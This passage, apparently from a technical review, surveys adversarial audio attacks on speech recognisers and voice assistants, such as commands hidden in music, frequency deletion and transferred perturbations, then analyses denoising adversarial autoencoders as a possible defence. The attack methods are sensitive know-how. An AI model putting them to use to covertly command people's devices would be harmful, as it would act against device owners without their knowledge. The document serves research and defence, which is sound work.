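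The perturbations were loud. Their SNRs ranged from 13.4 dB, where the perturbation has about a fifth of the music's amplitude, down to 0.2 dB, where the two are almost equal. Between 32% and 56% of the 25 online listeners who judged each clip noticed something abnormal. None heard the phrase, and at most two of the 25 picked it from a list of eight. Without averaging over rooms, the perturbation for "hello world" had to be 13 to 16 dB louder, which made it stronger than the music.

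Eight years later, quiet attacks through the air remain unreliable. Protopopov attacked wav2vec 2.0 using a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's built-in microphone. Each optimisation step passed the recording through more than 700 simulated rooms and summed the gradients. It also added a random length of silence before and after the recording, because a live recogniser does not always divide the sound into windows at the same points. The attack penalised energy above the masking threshold and increased the penalty's weight, λ, whenever the model produced the target sentence in every simulated room.

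| Simulations in the optimisation | Exact target in 10 plays, λ = 0 | Exact target in 10 plays, λ = 0.15 | Target WER, λ = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 4 | 9% |
| No loudspeaker and microphone filter | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| No time shifts | 0 | 1 | 24% |
| No rooms | 0 | 0 | 87% |

Each cell comes from a single recording, so the difference between four successes and two means little. The drop in successes without simulated rooms is much clearer. Protopopov was surprised that the penalty, meant to hide the perturbation, also made it work better. But λ increases only after the attack succeeds in every room, and the full version with λ = 0.15 took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for λ = 0, so the longer search may explain some or all of the improvement. The result still sounded like noise, and the number of steps grew exponentially with λ, so Protopopov stopped before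 reaching an attack that nobody would notice.

### Commands for phones and smart speakers

The early attacks on commercial assistants turned a command into noise rather than disguising it as other speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) built on an attack against Google Now, an assistant that Google has since replaced. That attack computed the features of a spoken command, then constructed a different sound with nearly the same features. The features leave out much of what people use to understand speech, so the new sound can be gibberish to a person and still work as a command. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) exploits the same omission, on the grounds that nearly all recognisers seem to start from a few standard kinds of feature.

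Reporters who tried the 2016 recordings had limited success, according to Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017). "OK, Google" worked most often, while "What is my current location" produced results as unrelated as "Frank Ocean". The reporters played YouTube clips from laptops, which probably degraded the sound. Carlini and colleagues also made commands for an open-source recogniser whose code they could inspect. These commands sounded like white noise, and no listener worked out even half of the words.

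Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, carried out the broadest test on assistants. They assumed that a company's device and its online transcription service use similar recognisers. For most services, about 1,500 queries with synthesised commands gave them enough labelled speech to train a small local recogniser that imitates the service. They then optimised each perturbation alternately on this substitute and on a larger, unrelated Kaldi model, and used pop songs as carriers. The results date from October 2019:

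| Target, through the air | Commands with at least one working recording | Mean SNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 9.0 dB |
| Google Home | 9 of 10 | 8.8 dB |
| Microsoft Cortana | 10 of 10 | 10.6 dB |
| Amazon Echo | 10 of 10 | 12.1 dB |
| IBM's transcription service, given a phone recording of the playback | 10 of 10 | 7.9 dB |

That is 98% of the commands, but a recording counted as working if the device obeyed it twice in up to 30 plays. A separate test from July 2019 better shows how often a single play succeeds. With the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres away, eight recordings triggered their devices in 46 of 80 plays. One command worked on an Echo from two metres away, and another worked on Cortana from 50 centimetres.

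To test whether a command played over music would work without any optimisation, Chen and colleagues mixed the same songs with ordinary synthesised speech at about the same SNR as their perturbations. One of the eight mixtures worked in nine plays out of ten, and the other seven never worked. When they made the speech loud enough to succeed about as often as the attack, 43% of listeners could recognise more than half of the command at first hearing. None could do so for the attack, although 66% noticed noise in the song.

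These results go out of date quickly. Recordings that controlled Apple's Siri in January 2019 had stopped working by July. Seven of eight plain mixtures of song and speech also failed on Siri, so Chen and colleagues suspected that Apple had changed the system to ignore speech over music. Microsoft has since retired Cortana. The figures show what was possible against the assistants of 2019, with ten commands per target and songs that the researchers had picked because they hid commands well. They don't show how often an attack would succeed against a current device across a noisy room.

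There is much less evidence that criminals use these attacks than that the attacks can work. According to The Next Web (2018), Carlini said in May 2018 that nobody had yet reported such use. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical navigation command hidden in a song on a car radio. Researchers carried out all the attacks described here.

### Removing sound instead of adding it

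The attack of Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, needs neither gradients nor a substitute model. Its name comes from a recogniser that transcribed the words "No Evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. The idea is that recognisers depend on faint parts of speech that people can do without. The attack splits the recording into frequency components X_k, deletes those weaker than a threshold τ, and puts the rest back together:

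$$x'=\mathrm{DFT}^{-1}\big(X_k\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,|X_k|\ge\tau\,]\big)$$

DFT is the discrete Fourier transform. A variant uses components derived from the recording itself. The attacker only has to find the lowest threshold τ that causes an error, and can do so by repeatedly halving the search range, raising τ if the transcript is still right and lowering it if the transcript is wrong. One second of audio has about 8,000 distinct frequencies, so 13 halvings are enough. Abdullah and colleagues allowed at most 15 queries per recording, and report that earlier black-box attacks with genetic algorithms needed hundreds of thousands.

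They tested the 1,000 most common English words on two Google services, Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech and Sphinx, an older recogniser that relies little on neural networks. Every system misrecognised at least 85% of the words before the distortion reached that of the GSM codec used in mobile telephony. Google's model for phone calls, which was trained on noisy data, was more resistant than its standard model. Vowels were the easiest sounds to attack. In a further study, 61 people transcribed a call containing altered passages, and the alterations made no statistically significant difference to their transcriptions.

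The attack is untargeted, and single words are an easy test because a recogniser has no surrounding sentence to correct a mistake. The estimate of how well the attack transfers is also indirect, because it is the share of successful recordings for one recogniser whose distortion is at least the average that another recogniser required. The commercial services of 2019 have since changed, but the method doesn't depend on any one model's parameters. The attack is also awkward for denoisers because it adds no signal to remove, so a denoiser would have to restore what is missing.

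### From one model to another

Attackers who cannot query a system rely on transfer, computing a perturbation on one model and hoping that it works on another. Targeted perturbations for speech have transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues played recordings from CommanderSong, an earlier attack designed for Kaldi, to four commercial assistants and had no success in 80 plays. They also trained a substitute for one of Google's services on 5,100 queries, and only one of four commands transferred. By comparison, they cite an attack on commercial image classifiers that achieved over 90% transfer with 800 queries, though on simple images.

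Researchers disagree about the reason. In a 2022 conference paper, Hadi Abdullah and colleagues emphasised differences between models in architecture, training data and settings. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) puts more weight on the perturbation, which may fit DeepSpeech so closely that it works on no other model. As evidence, it notes that CommanderSong recordings optimised under random noise transferred from Kaldi to a recogniser made by the Chinese company iFlytek. If this is right, the noise that helps a perturbation keep working when played aloud in a room also helps it transfer to another model. But CommanderSong's failure on all four assistants suggests that such robustness is not enough.

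Transfer is far easier when the two models are related. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings (fine-tuning), and keep the result private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, computed untargeted perturbations on four public models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and fed them to fine-tuned copies without ever querying the copies. Two of the models, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, are self-supervised (they learn from untranscribed speech first). The WERs below are averages over Polish, Portuguese and Arabic:

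| Model | Public model, attacked | Fine-tuned copy, no attack | Fine-tuned copy, same attack | Copy trained with TransferBreaker, same attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper medium | 143% | 16% | 93% | 27% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 148% | 16% | 83% | 26% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 115% | 18% | 100% | 31% |
| MMS 1B | 137% | 16% | 93% | 26% |

Fine-tuning weakened the attack, but the transcripts were still useless. When Nafez and colleagues increased the Polish training set from 30 to 1,000 hours, the word error rate under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%. Keeping a fine-tuned model secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can guess which public model it came from.

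These results are consistent with the failures with commercial assistants. Nafez and colleagues' attacks only had to cause errors, and they transferred between a model and one derived directly from it, whereas CommanderSong had to make an unrelated system produce one particular sentence. The results also do not show that a self-supervised model is vulnerable to perturbations made using an unrelated model.

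Their defence changes the fine-tuning. For each recording it computes a perturbation δ, either on the public model alone or with the gradients of both models combined, and then minimises

$$L(f_t(x),y)+\lambda_1L(f_t(x+\delta),y)+\frac{\lambda_2}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here f_t is the private model, and h_t and h_b are the d-element internal representations of the private and public models. The first two terms reward correct transcripts with and without the attack. The third keeps the private model's representation of the attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one. The method reduced the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. It also raised benign WER from 16.4% to 18.9%.

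An attacker who knows the defence can raise the error rate further. Nafez and colleagues tested an attacker who had the public model but neither the private model's parameters nor its training data. The attacker trained a substitute on different data with the same defence. Across six combinations of model and language, perturbations from the substitute raised the average WER to 43%, compared with 24% for perturbations from the public model. Nafez and colleagues also report that defences which preprocess the audio often fail against transferred attacks and may make ordinary transcription worse.

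### Perturbations that protect the speaker

Transfer can also help people keep their conversations private. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, which alters a caller's speech so that an eavesdropper's recogniser fails but the person at the other end can still follow. The caller cannot know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses, and the call is live, so the alteration has to work on any model and any sentence.

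AudioShield uses a variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder E compresses speech into a code and whose decoder D turns the code back into sound. It adds one fixed perturbation to the code instead of the waveform:

$$x'=D(E(x)+\delta)$$

Jin and colleagues optimised δ on DeepSpeech 2 to produce the phrase "open the door", with a second term in the objective that pulls δ towards the code of a recording of that phrase. The phrase only guides the search, since they counted the protection as successful if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong, even if the phrase did not appear.

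On 2,000 short recordings, AudioShield succeeded 91% of the time against Google's transcription service, 78% against Amazon's and 85% against Whisper large-v3. The universal perturbation of Neekhara and colleagues reached 31%, 32% and 24%. Played from a laptop, AudioShield's recordings were less reliable:

| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
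| Amazon Alexa | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Apple Siri | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

These results are the best of three plays for each recording, so a single play would do worse. AudioShield also degrades the sound. Listeners rated its quality 2.9 out of 5, which is well above the 1.2 to 1.6 for three competing methods but still not good. They did not write down what they heard, so the scores don't measure how much of a protected call a person would understand. This makes it hard to say how much of the recogniser's failure comes from the attack and how much from poor sound.

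Jin and colleagues also tried to undo the protection by passing the altered speech through the autoencoder again. The WER was 105%, and the result was unintelligible to people. However, the autoencoder had not been trained to remove perturbations, so this test is little evidence of how a network trained to remove them would perform. Smoothing the waveform or reducing its sampling rate also barely helped the eavesdropper.

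An update that disables an attack, as may have happened with Siri, protects users from then on, but later recognisers may also defeat the perturbations that callers use to keep their speech private. An eavesdropper who has stored a call can run it through every later recogniser, and the caller can no longer change the perturbation. Jin and colleagues tested only the recognisers available at the time.

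## How a denoising adversarial autoencoder works

A denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE) learns to clean its input, unlike the autoencoder Jin and colleagues used to try to undo their own protection. The DAAE combines two older designs, the denoising autoencoder (DAE) and the adversarial autoencoder (AAE), which both extend a plain autoencoder.

### From copying to repairing

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E turns an input x into a code z, usually a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder R turns the code into a reconstruction x̂ = R(E(x)). Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction resemble the input, so the data doesn't need labels.

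One measure of the mismatch is the squared distance between x and x̂. For images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, also give the cross-entropy, which sums over the pixels k:

$$L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x,\hat x)=-\sum_k\big[x_k\log\hat x_k+(1-x_k)\log(1-\hat x_k)\big]$$

A white pixel (x = 1) costs 0.11 if the decoder outputs 0.9, and 2.3 if it outputs 0.1.

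If the code has as many numbers as the input, the two networks can score perfectly by passing the input through unchanged, and they learn nothing about the data. A short code rules this out. Vincent and colleagues ruled it out in another way, by damaging the input. They set a fixed share of the pixels, chosen at random, to zero, gave the damaged copy x̃ to the encoder, and compared the reconstruction with the undamaged original:

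$$\min_{E,R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\mathrm{rec}}\big(x,\,R(E(\tilde x))\big)\big]$$

Copying the input now scores badly because the copy includes the damage. To fill in a blank pixel, the networks have to use the surrounding pixels, so they must learn which pixel values tend to occur together. The method also works with other kinds of random damage, such as added noise.

Vincent and colleagues wanted an encoder whose codes would give a classifier a good starting point, not a tool for cleaning images. They corrupted data only during training, and they no longer needed the reconstruction once training was over. Putting a DAE in front of a speech recogniser is a different use, which depends on the reconstruction.

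### Shaping the codes

A DAE's codes can lie anywhere. Decoding a randomly chosen code will probably produce nonsense, since the decoder has only learned to handle codes that the encoder produces.

*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani et al., 2015) dealt with this by adding a discriminator. The designer first chooses a simple distribution for the codes, called the prior, often a Gaussian (a bell curve in every dimension of the code). The discriminator receives some codes from the encoder and some drawn from the prior, and outputs the probability that a code came from the prior. Training alternates between two phases. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder learn to rebuild the input. In the regularisation phase, the discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of code apart, and then the encoder learns to make its codes harder to distinguish from those drawn from the prior.

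The discriminator compares the prior with the codes of all the data taken together:

$$q(z)=\int q(z\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here p(x) is the distribution of the data, and q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives to the input x. The codes of any single input can be far from Gaussian. A variational autoencoder, which AudioShield uses, applies a penalty to each input separately. When Makhzani and colleagues trained both kinds on handwritten digits with two-dimensional codes, the AAE's codes filled the Gaussian, whereas the variational autoencoder left gaps where no digit mapped. The discriminator needs only samples from the prior, not a formula for it, so the researchers could also arrange the codes in a spiral.

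### One training step

Creswell and Bharath (2017), in *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders*, combined the two ideas by corrupting the input of an AAE. One step of training on a batch of N images goes as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every image x to get a corrupted copy x̃.
2. Encode the corrupted copies, z = E(x̃), and decode the codes, x̂ = R(z).
3. Compute L_rec between each reconstruction and its clean original, and adjust the encoder and decoder to lower it.
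4. Label the codes of the corrupted images "fake", and draw N "real" codes from the prior.
5. Adjust the discriminator to lower its own loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{dis}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log D(z_i^{\mathrm{real}})-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\big(1-D(z_i^{\mathrm{fake}})\big)$$

6. Hold the discriminator fixed, and adjust the encoder to lower

$$L_{\mathrm{prior}}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\big(1-D(z_i^{\mathrm{fake}})\big)$$

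(Creswell and Bharath's printed algorithm swaps x and x̂ in the cross-entropy. The formula of Vincent and colleagues is the correct one.)

Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.9 for every real code and 0.2 for every fake one. Then L_dis is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 = 0.33, and L_prior is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If step 6 changes the fake codes so that the discriminator outputs 0.5 for them, L_prior falls to −0.69. Once the real and fake codes have the same distribution, the best the discriminator can do is output 0.5 for every code, which gives L_dis = 2 ln 2 = 1.39.

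The loss in step 6 can make training difficult. *Improving Sampling from Generative Autoencoders with Markov Chains* (Creswell, Arulkumaran and Bharath, 2016), which describes an earlier DAAE, therefore minimises −log D(z) for the fake codes instead. This loss has the same solution.

The corruption in these steps is random, and the discriminator sees only codes, never images.

### One corrupted code or an average of several

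Creswell and Bharath also propose a second version, the integrating DAAE (iDAAE), which differs only in step 4. It corrupts each image M times, encodes all the copies and gives the discriminator their average:

$$\hat z_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}E(\tilde x_{i,j})$$

They found M = 5 enough for most experiments, although training time may grow in proportion to M.

Adding noise to an image scatters its codes. The DAAE fits these scattered codes to the prior, while the iDAAE first averages out most of the scatter. In Creswell and Bharath's plots for photographs of faces, the codes of corrupted faces match the prior in the DAAE, and the codes of the original faces match it in the iDAAE.

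To generate a new image with an iDAAE, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it. With a DAAE, this gave poor images. Creswell and Bharath's remedy is a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. It starts from any code and repeatedly decodes it, corrupts the resulting image and encodes that:

$$z^{(t+1)}=E\big(C(R(z^{(t)}))\big)$$

C is the corruption from step 1. They prove that the chain converges to the distribution of codes that the decoder needs, wherever it starts. The proof assumes ideally trained networks and enough noise for the corrupted versions of neighbouring images to overlap.

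Creswell and Bharath say the chain is necessary because a DAAE matches only the codes of corrupted images to the prior. This explanation is incomplete, because the decoder was trained on those same codes. If they matched the prior perfectly, a code drawn from the prior would be as good as any the decoder was trained on. The 2016 paper gives a more convincing reason. Discriminator training enforces the prior only softly, so the distribution of the codes differs somewhat from the prior, and the chain moves samples back toward that distribution.

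One round of the chain raised the DAAE's score on Sprites, a collection of small drawn game characters, from 2,056 to 2,261. The AAE scored 2,085 and the iDAAE 2,122. The score is the log-likelihood of real images given the model's samples. Higher is better, though Creswell and Bharath warn that the measure is not always reliable. More rounds lowered the score. On handwritten digits, five rounds turned a "1" into a "2", and the digit 4 disappeared from the samples. They suspect that repetition pushes images towards the most common kinds in the training data. Passing a recording through such a network several times could therefore make it more like typical speech and less like what the speaker said.

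### Results on images

The hardest test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, with 20 examples of each. Creswell and Bharath trained the autoencoders on 19 examples of each of 964 characters, using codes of 200 numbers and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to identify the character from its code, and tested it on the remaining example of each. A second test used 20 characters that were not used to train the autoencoders. They compared the results with those from the same tests on codes from principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses images by taking weighted sums of pixels.

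| Accuracy with codes from | PCA | AAE | DAAE | iDAAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 964 familiar characters | 31.02% | 18.36% | 31.74% | 34.02% |
| 20 new characters | 76.75% | 78.75% | 83.00% | 78.25% |

Training on corrupted images raised the AAE's poor accuracy on the 964 familiar characters by more than 13 points, but PCA, which needs no neural network, did almost as well as the DAAE. With one test image per character, the DAAE got only seven more images right than PCA. In the 400 trials of the second test, the DAAE got 17 more right than the AAE, and the iDAAE got two fewer.

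Creswell and Bharath also measured the mean squared error of the reconstructions on four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (photographs of faces).

| Model | Omniglot | Sprites | MNIST | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| DAAE | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.501 |
| iDAAE | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.495 |

The improvement is large only on Omniglot. The MNIST column is doubtful because an appendix to the same paper gives 0.023 for the DAAE and 0.022 for the iDAAE, both worse than the AAE. The AAE had the easier task, according to the appendix, because its inputs were not corrupted. On CelebA, classifiers predicted 12 facial attributes from the codes, and the DAAE beat the AAE on four, including blond hair and wearing a hat.

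These experiments isolate the effect of corruption, because the AAE is a DAAE without it. Isolating the effect of the discriminator would have required a comparison with a DAE of the same architecture. Creswell and Bharath used only random noise as corruption and tested no attacks. Researchers still use DAAEs in other fields. For example, *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range* (2026) describes training one in work on inferring unknown quantities from indirect measurements.

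### Why a denoiser might remove a perturbation

The main reason to expect protection from such a model is theoretical. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the best possible denoiser does if the noise ε is Gaussian and the loss is the squared error. Its output for a corrupted input x̃ is an average over all the clean inputs that could lie behind it:

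$$r^*(\tilde x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[p(\tilde x-\varepsilon)\,(\tilde x-\varepsilon)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[p(\tilde x-\varepsilon)\big]}$$

Here p is the density of the clean data, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. As the noise variance σ² becomes small, the formula approaches

$$r^*(\tilde x)\approx\tilde x+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(\tilde x)$$

The last term points in the direction in which the data density rises fastest, so the denoiser moves its input towards more likely data. It moves the input further where the density rises more steeply.

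Vincent and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. Clean data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. Random corruption pushes an input off the surface, and the denoiser projects it back. The denoiser should also remove an adversarial perturbation that pushes the input off the surface, even though it was not trained on attacks.

How much disappears depends on the direction. Suppose that the clean data have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s² along some direction, and that the noise has variance σ². Alain and Bengio's first formula then gives exactly

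$$r^*(\tilde x)=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,\tilde x$$

A perturbation along that direction shrinks by the same fraction. With a noise variance of 0.25, which is what Creswell and Bharath used on Omniglot, a shift of 0.1 fares as follows:

| Variance of the clean data | Fraction kept | What remains of a shift of 0.1 | Shift needed for 0.1 to remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
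| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 2.6 |

(The small-noise formula would be badly wrong in the second row. It turns the shift of 0.1 into −2.4, because the noise variance is 25 times the data variance.)

The denoiser removes 96% of the shift as noise in the direction where clean inputs hardly differ from one another, but keeps 80% of it as content where they differ a lot. Perturbations that resemble real variation therefore largely survive. The denoiser also removes 96% of any real difference between recordings in the low-variance direction. This could hurt a recogniser even without an attack, since Abdullah and colleagues caused errors just by deleting faint frequencies.

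A denoiser can remove random noise very well and still be weak against an attack. For example, one second of audio might have 16,000 directions, with a data variance of 1 in 160 of them and 0.01 in the rest. A random perturbation of length 0.1 has only about 1% of its energy in those 160 directions, and denoising reduces its length to about 0.009. If an attacker puts a perturbation of the same length entirely into those directions, a length of 0.08 remains, about nine times as much.

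Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, prove a related result for data on curved surfaces. The denoiser can correct only noise that points away from the surface, not along it. If the surface has d dimensions and the input has D, the uncorrected part has roughly d/D of the noise's energy. Yan and colleagues call this negligible when D is much larger than d. That is true for random noise, which rarely points along the surface, but an attacker can choose noise that does.

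Some evidence from images suggests that attackers do not usually happen to find the directions a denoiser fails to correct. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2018 which found that adversarial images lie in regions of low probability, where a denoiser has the most to correct. A denoiser may therefore be able to remove much of an attack that was computed without regard to it. AudioShield may be harder to undo because it perturbs an autoencoder's code and then decodes the result, which probably keeps part of the change close to natural variation in speech.

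### What the discriminator adds

Alain and Bengio's theorem concerns only the reconstruction loss, not the discriminator. Step 6 of the training can even work against the theorem's result, because the encoder must also satisfy an objective unrelated to removing noise.

One possible benefit is that the codes fill the prior. If they leave no gaps, every code in the region decodes to something realistic, so a perturbed input that receives an unusual code should still yield a plausible output. That output may still be wrong, however, and if the denoiser turns an attacked recording into clear speech with the wrong words, the attacker has succeeded. A filled code space also puts the codes of different digits or words right next to each other, and Makhzani and colleagues describe sharp transitions between neighbouring regions of their digit codes.

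A second possible benefit is that similar inputs might receive similar codes, so a small perturbation could not move the code far. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, show that for text this benefit comes from the corruption, not the discriminator. They prove that in an AAE with sufficiently flexible networks, any one-to-one assignment of sentences to codes allows the same reconstruction loss, and the codes as a whole match the prior in every case. When training includes corruption, assignments that place similar sentences close together do better, because the decoder can then recover the original from the code of any nearby variant.

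Shen and colleagues illustrated this with 500 strings of zeros and ones in five clusters. An AAE reconstructed every string perfectly and matched the prior, yet mixed the clusters together in its code space. The same network kept the clusters apart when each digit had a 20% chance of being flipped during training. On restaurant reviews, they took the ten sentences closest in wording to each sentence and counted how many also had nearby codes. The count was about 1.5 to 2 times as high for the DAAE as for the AAE. They corrupted sentences by deleting words at random, so these results apply to typical changes to a sentence rather than the worst possible one. Sound is also continuous, unlike text, so an AAE trained on it is less likely to assign codes completely arbitrarily.

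*Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants* (2024) gives indirect support for shaping the codes. It reports that a variational autoencoder has a smooth code space and a denoising autoencoder does not, and suggests that smoothness could allow much simpler denoising methods. But a variational autoencoder shapes its codes with an explicit penalty on each input, so the finding may not carry over to codes shaped by a discriminator.

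### Why there is no guarantee

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues define it, minimises the loss under the worst perturbation within a limit, whereas the DAAE minimises the average loss over random corruption. A perturbation that ruins the reconstruction but almost never arises from random noise adds almost nothing to that average, so training does little to correct it. Yan and colleagues' bounds are also averages over random noise. The discriminator has the same limitation, because it compares the prior with the codes of randomly corrupted inputs, and the code of an attacked input can lie far outside that distribution.

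Even a perfect denoiser can make some perturbations larger. Suppose that the clean value is always −1 or +1, each equally often, and that the noise variance is again 0.25. The best denoiser is then

$$r^*(\tilde x)=\tanh(4\tilde x)$$

The denoiser works very well near +1, where shifting the input from 1 to 0.9 changes the output by less than 0.001. But shifting the input by the same amount from −0.05 to +0.05 changes the output from −0.20 to +0.20, a change four times as large as the shift. Near the midpoint between the two clean values, a tiny change in the input reverses which one the output is closer to. Alain and Bengio observed this in a DAE trained on points along a spiral. It moved inputs close to the spiral back to the nearest arm, but the direction of the correction flipped halfway between two arms.

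Yan and colleagues found the same ambiguity in handwritten digits under heavy noise. They added two samples of random noise to the same "1", and the denoiser rebuilt one copy as a "1" and the other as a "7". Their error bound for classes that meet or overlap has an extra term proportional to the share of the data near the meeting points. Random noise causes such a switch only occasionally, but an attacker can try to cause one deliberately. In speech, an attacker would naturally target words that sound alike.

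Real denoisers also fall short of the ideal one. Alain and Bengio show a DAE that worked well near the spiral but, further away, moved inputs towards regions with no data. They attribute such failures to too little network capacity and to training that got stuck in a poor solution. Weak training noise causes a similar problem, because the network is never trained on inputs far from the data.

The reconstruction loss is also the wrong measure for a defence because it only compares signals, and a recogniser can react strongly to a very small difference between them, as Whisper did in Prescott and colleagues' experiment. A denoiser can therefore achieve a very low squared error and still leave enough of the perturbation to spoil the transcript.

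Yang and colleagues set out conditions under which cleaning an image would provably protect a classifier. The autoencoder must reconstruct the clean image to within a known error, and the classifier's output for every code must match what a person would see in the decoded image. The cleaning step must also reduce the attacked image's reconstruction error to the level for clean images. Training a DAAE lowers the reconstruction error on average but does not limit it for individual inputs, and none of the DAAE's three losses uses the output of a classifier or recogniser.

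## Autoencoders and discriminators tested on ordinary noise

Experiments on noisy speech measure whether a recogniser gets the words right, which the DAAE's training losses do not. Researchers have tested denoising autoencoders and discriminators separately in this way. For adversarial autoencoders, the evidence from speech comes from a different task, emotion recognition. Most of these experiments involved no attacks, and many of the results date from 2012 to 2019, when recognisers were much weaker.

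### Pairs of clean and noisy speech

Vincent and colleagues corrupted images by blanking out pixels, whereas speech researchers usually mix traffic, music or other voices into a clean recording, often with simulated room echoes. The clean and noisy versions are aligned in time, so every noisy frame has a clean counterpart that a network can learn to predict. Most such pairs are artificial, because a microphone in a noisy room can't also record the same speech without the noise.

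In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Noise Reduction in Robust ASR*, Maas et al. (2012) trained a denoising autoencoder on pairs from Aurora2, a collection of spoken digits with added noise. It performed about as well as existing methods for cleaning a recogniser's features. Feng, Zhang and Glass (2014), in *Speech Feature Denoising and Dereverberation via Deep Autoencoders*, used harder material, the CHiME-WSJ0 corpus. It consists of newspaper sentences with the echoes of a family living room and noises recorded in the same room. Their network g receives 15 consecutive noisy frames, about 165 milliseconds of sound, and predicts the 39 clean features of the middle one:

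$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i\big\|x_i-g(\tilde x_{i-7},\dots,\tilde x_{i+7})\big\|_2^2$$

The neighbouring frames help because echoes carry each sound over into the frames that follow.

Feng and colleagues then retrained the recogniser on the denoised features. Averaged over six noise levels, its WER was 34%, compared with 55% for the same kind of recogniser trained directly on the noisy features. The reduction was smallest (16.7 points) when the noise had twice the amplitude of the speech (an SNR of −6 dB) and largest (25.1 points) when the two were equally strong.

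These are large improvements over a recogniser that had already been trained on noisy speech, but the set-up favoured the denoiser. The recogniser was a hybrid whose acoustic model used Gaussian mixtures, so the denoiser was the only neural network in the system. Retraining also let the recogniser adapt to any errors from the denoiser, which can't happen when a denoiser is placed in front of a finished recogniser.

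### Discriminators on noisy speech

The discriminator in a DAAE receives only codes, whereas in a generative adversarial network (GAN) for speech enhancement it receives the cleaned speech itself, along with the noisy input, and is trained to distinguish it from genuine clean speech. Donahue, Li and Prabhavalkar (2017) trained such a GAN on log-mel features in *Exploring Speech Enhancement with Generative Adversarial Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*. Their loss combined a term based on the discriminator's output with the L1 error, the average absolute difference from the clean features, which they weighted 100 times as heavily.

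On speech with noise and echoes, an encoder-decoder recogniser trained only on clean recordings had a word error rate (WER) of 72.2%. Donahue and colleagues' GAN reduced this to 33.3%. Training the recogniser on noisy speech, without a denoiser, reduced it to 20.3%. Putting the GAN in front of this second recogniser raised its WER to 25.4%. An earlier GAN that works on the waveform made both recognisers worse, apparently because it could not handle echoes.

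They also trained the same denoiser without the discriminator, using the L1 error alone, which is the comparison missing for the DAAE.

| What the noise-trained recogniser receives | L1 error and discriminator | L1 error alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned speech, no retraining | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Cleaned speech, after retraining | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Noisy and cleaned speech together, after retraining | 17.6% | 17.1% |

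The discriminator made the denoiser less useful in every row, although its output looked more realistic to Donahue and colleagues. Realistic detail doesn't help a recogniser unless it matches what the speaker produced. The GAN beat plain training on noisy speech only in the bottom row, where the recogniser could still use the original input.

Sriram, Jun and colleagues (2017) report a more favourable result in *Robust Speech Recognition Using Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained the recogniser itself with a GAN objective, without a separate denoiser, and this improved its recognition of simulated distant speech.

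Another method, closer to the DAAE, trains a second network on the recogniser's internal features. Shinohara (2016), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*, added a classifier that guesses which of 17 noise conditions a frame came from. The lower layers of the recogniser, with parameters θ, learn to identify speech sounds while making the classifier fail:

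$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{speech}}}{\partial\theta}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{noise}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

Here η is the step size and α is the weight of the second aim. The minus sign in the brackets reverses the classifier's gradient, so the features lose information about the noise. The average WER over 12 kinds of noise fell only from 7.84% to 7.68%. WER fell for all four kinds used in training but rose for three of the eight new ones, including factory noise (from 12.17% to 12.92%). Shinohara found no clear explanation for the differences.

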